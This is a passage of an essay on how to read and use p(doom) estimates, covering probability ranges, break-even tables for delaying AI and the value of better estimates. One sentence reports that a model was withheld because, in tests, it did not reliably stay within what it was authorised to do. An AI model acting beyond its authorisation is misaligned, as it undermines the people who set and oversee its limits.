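A range can mean two things. Aryeh Englander, who wrote about these methods as a doctoral student, leans towards what he calls second-order probabilities in *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*. In this sense, a forecaster who says "2 to 20 per cent" has a view about how likely each value in the range is. If she thinks 2 and 20 are equally likely and rules out everything between, her credence in catastrophe is the average, 11 per cent. If she has to make a single choice and can't learn more first,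 she can use the 11 per cent and ignore the range, but the range matters if she can investigate before choosing, as with the coin of unknown bias.

She might instead say "2 to 20 per cent" and refuse to weight the values. This is an imprecise probability, and without weights it has no average. She can still reject any option that is worse than another at every value in the range. But if one policy is better at 2 per cent and another at 20, she needs a further rule, such as choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad.

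Imprecise probabilities suit thin evidence because they don't force people to invent weights. But the ends of the range can be as arbitrary as a single figure, since few people could say why they chose 2 per cent instead of 1.7. And a range wide enough to satisfy everyone would run from LeCun's 0.01 per cent to Yampolskiy's 99.9, which excludes almost nothing.

Two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions if one has much better evidence behind it or reasonable people disagree about it much less, according to work by Friedman and Zeckhauser that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do poorly on both counts. A policymaker who hears only "10 per cent" doesn't learn how good the evidence is or how much people disagree, so it may be more useful to report both with the figure.

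### What a figure changes in a decision

Englander would start by asking at what values of p(doom) people would change their decisions. They can stop estimating if every plausible estimate lies between 10 and 90 per cent and they would make the same choice at either end of that range.

Many precautions against AI risk are worth taking across a wide range of estimates of extinction risk. Suppose a company can cheaply cut its testing agents off from the internet. That is worth doing whether the risk of extinction is 20 per cent or 2 per cent, and it would be worth doing to prevent ordinary break-ins even if the risk were zero. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, a reason that doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk.

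A comment on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* describes a hypothetical decision-maker who loses patience with a forecaster's 27.45 per cent and wants to know how to halve the risk, whatever it is. It recommends robust decision-making, which means looking for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures. But she can ignore the number only while halving the risk takes little money or effort. Halving a 20 per cent risk removes ten percentage points, while halving a 0.002 per cent risk removes a thousandth of one and so justifies much less spending.

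A delay is a harder case, because it costs something. Suppose that advanced AI would lead to medicines that save 5 million lives a year, so that postponing it for a year costs 5 million lives. Suppose also that a year of extra safety work would remove some share of the risk of extinction, and count only the 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of lives saved is then

8 billion × p(doom) × share of the risk removed.

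| Share of the risk that a year's delay removes | Expected lives saved if p(doom) is 2% | Expected lives saved if p(doom) is 20% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 160,000 | 1.6 million | Don't delay, at either figure |
| 1% | 1.6 million | 16 million | Delay only at 20% |
| 5% | 8 million | 80 million | Delay, at either figure |

Whether p(doom) is 2 or 20 per cent changes the decision only in the middle row, where the break-even point is 6.25 per cent. In the other rows, refining the estimate within that range would not change the decision.

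We can also use the middle row to calculate how much a better estimate would help. If 2 and 20 per cent are equally likely, the average is 11 per cent, and a delay saves 8.8 million lives in expectation but loses 5 million, for a net gain of 3.8 million. If people could first find out which figure was right, they would delay only if it was 20 per cent. Delaying in that case saves a net 11 million lives, and there is a one-in-two chance of it, so the expected gain is 5.5 million. Knowing the right figure would therefore save another 1.7 million lives in expectation. This is a good reason to research the risk, though another survey of opinions probably wouldn't tell us which figure is right.

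Everything in the table depends on whose lives count. If we include the 10¹⁶ future lives in one of Bostrom's estimates, the break-even point in the middle row falls to about one in 20 million. Almost any p(doom) then justifies a delay, so its exact value no longer matters. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager and don't want governments to use it. Jonas's rule forbids staking humanity's existence for any gain, so it also makes the size of the figure unimportant.

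Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Many sensible measures qualify, including the cheap ones above. But the second requirement excludes every policy whose only benefit is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, if it has any downside. In the table, it would rule out a delay that saved 80 million lives in expectation, because the delay would do no good if the risk were negligible. For such policies, the rule leads to the same decision as assuming a p(doom) of zero, an estimate that nobody has justified either. The reader who asked about uncertainty raised this too, and wanted policies that would also help if the risk were high.

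The table also shows that a decision about delay depends as much on the share of the risk removed as on p(doom). Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay complains that p(doom) figures don't estimate how much an action would reduce the risk. We can work out the danger from an asteroid if people do nothing, and then how much a defence would reduce it. But it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means for AI, since companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them.

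Gowers gives a figure of the right kind when he says that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He means a tenth of a percentage point, so his calculation doesn't depend on the total risk, as long as it is at least that large. He doesn't claim to know that mathematicians could achieve this reduction. The panel run by MIT and the University of Queensland came closer to an estimate, because the same experts assessed each risk both on the present path and with cost-effective safeguards. The difference between their two answers is still only a judgement, but it concerns the reduction in risk that a government would be paying for.
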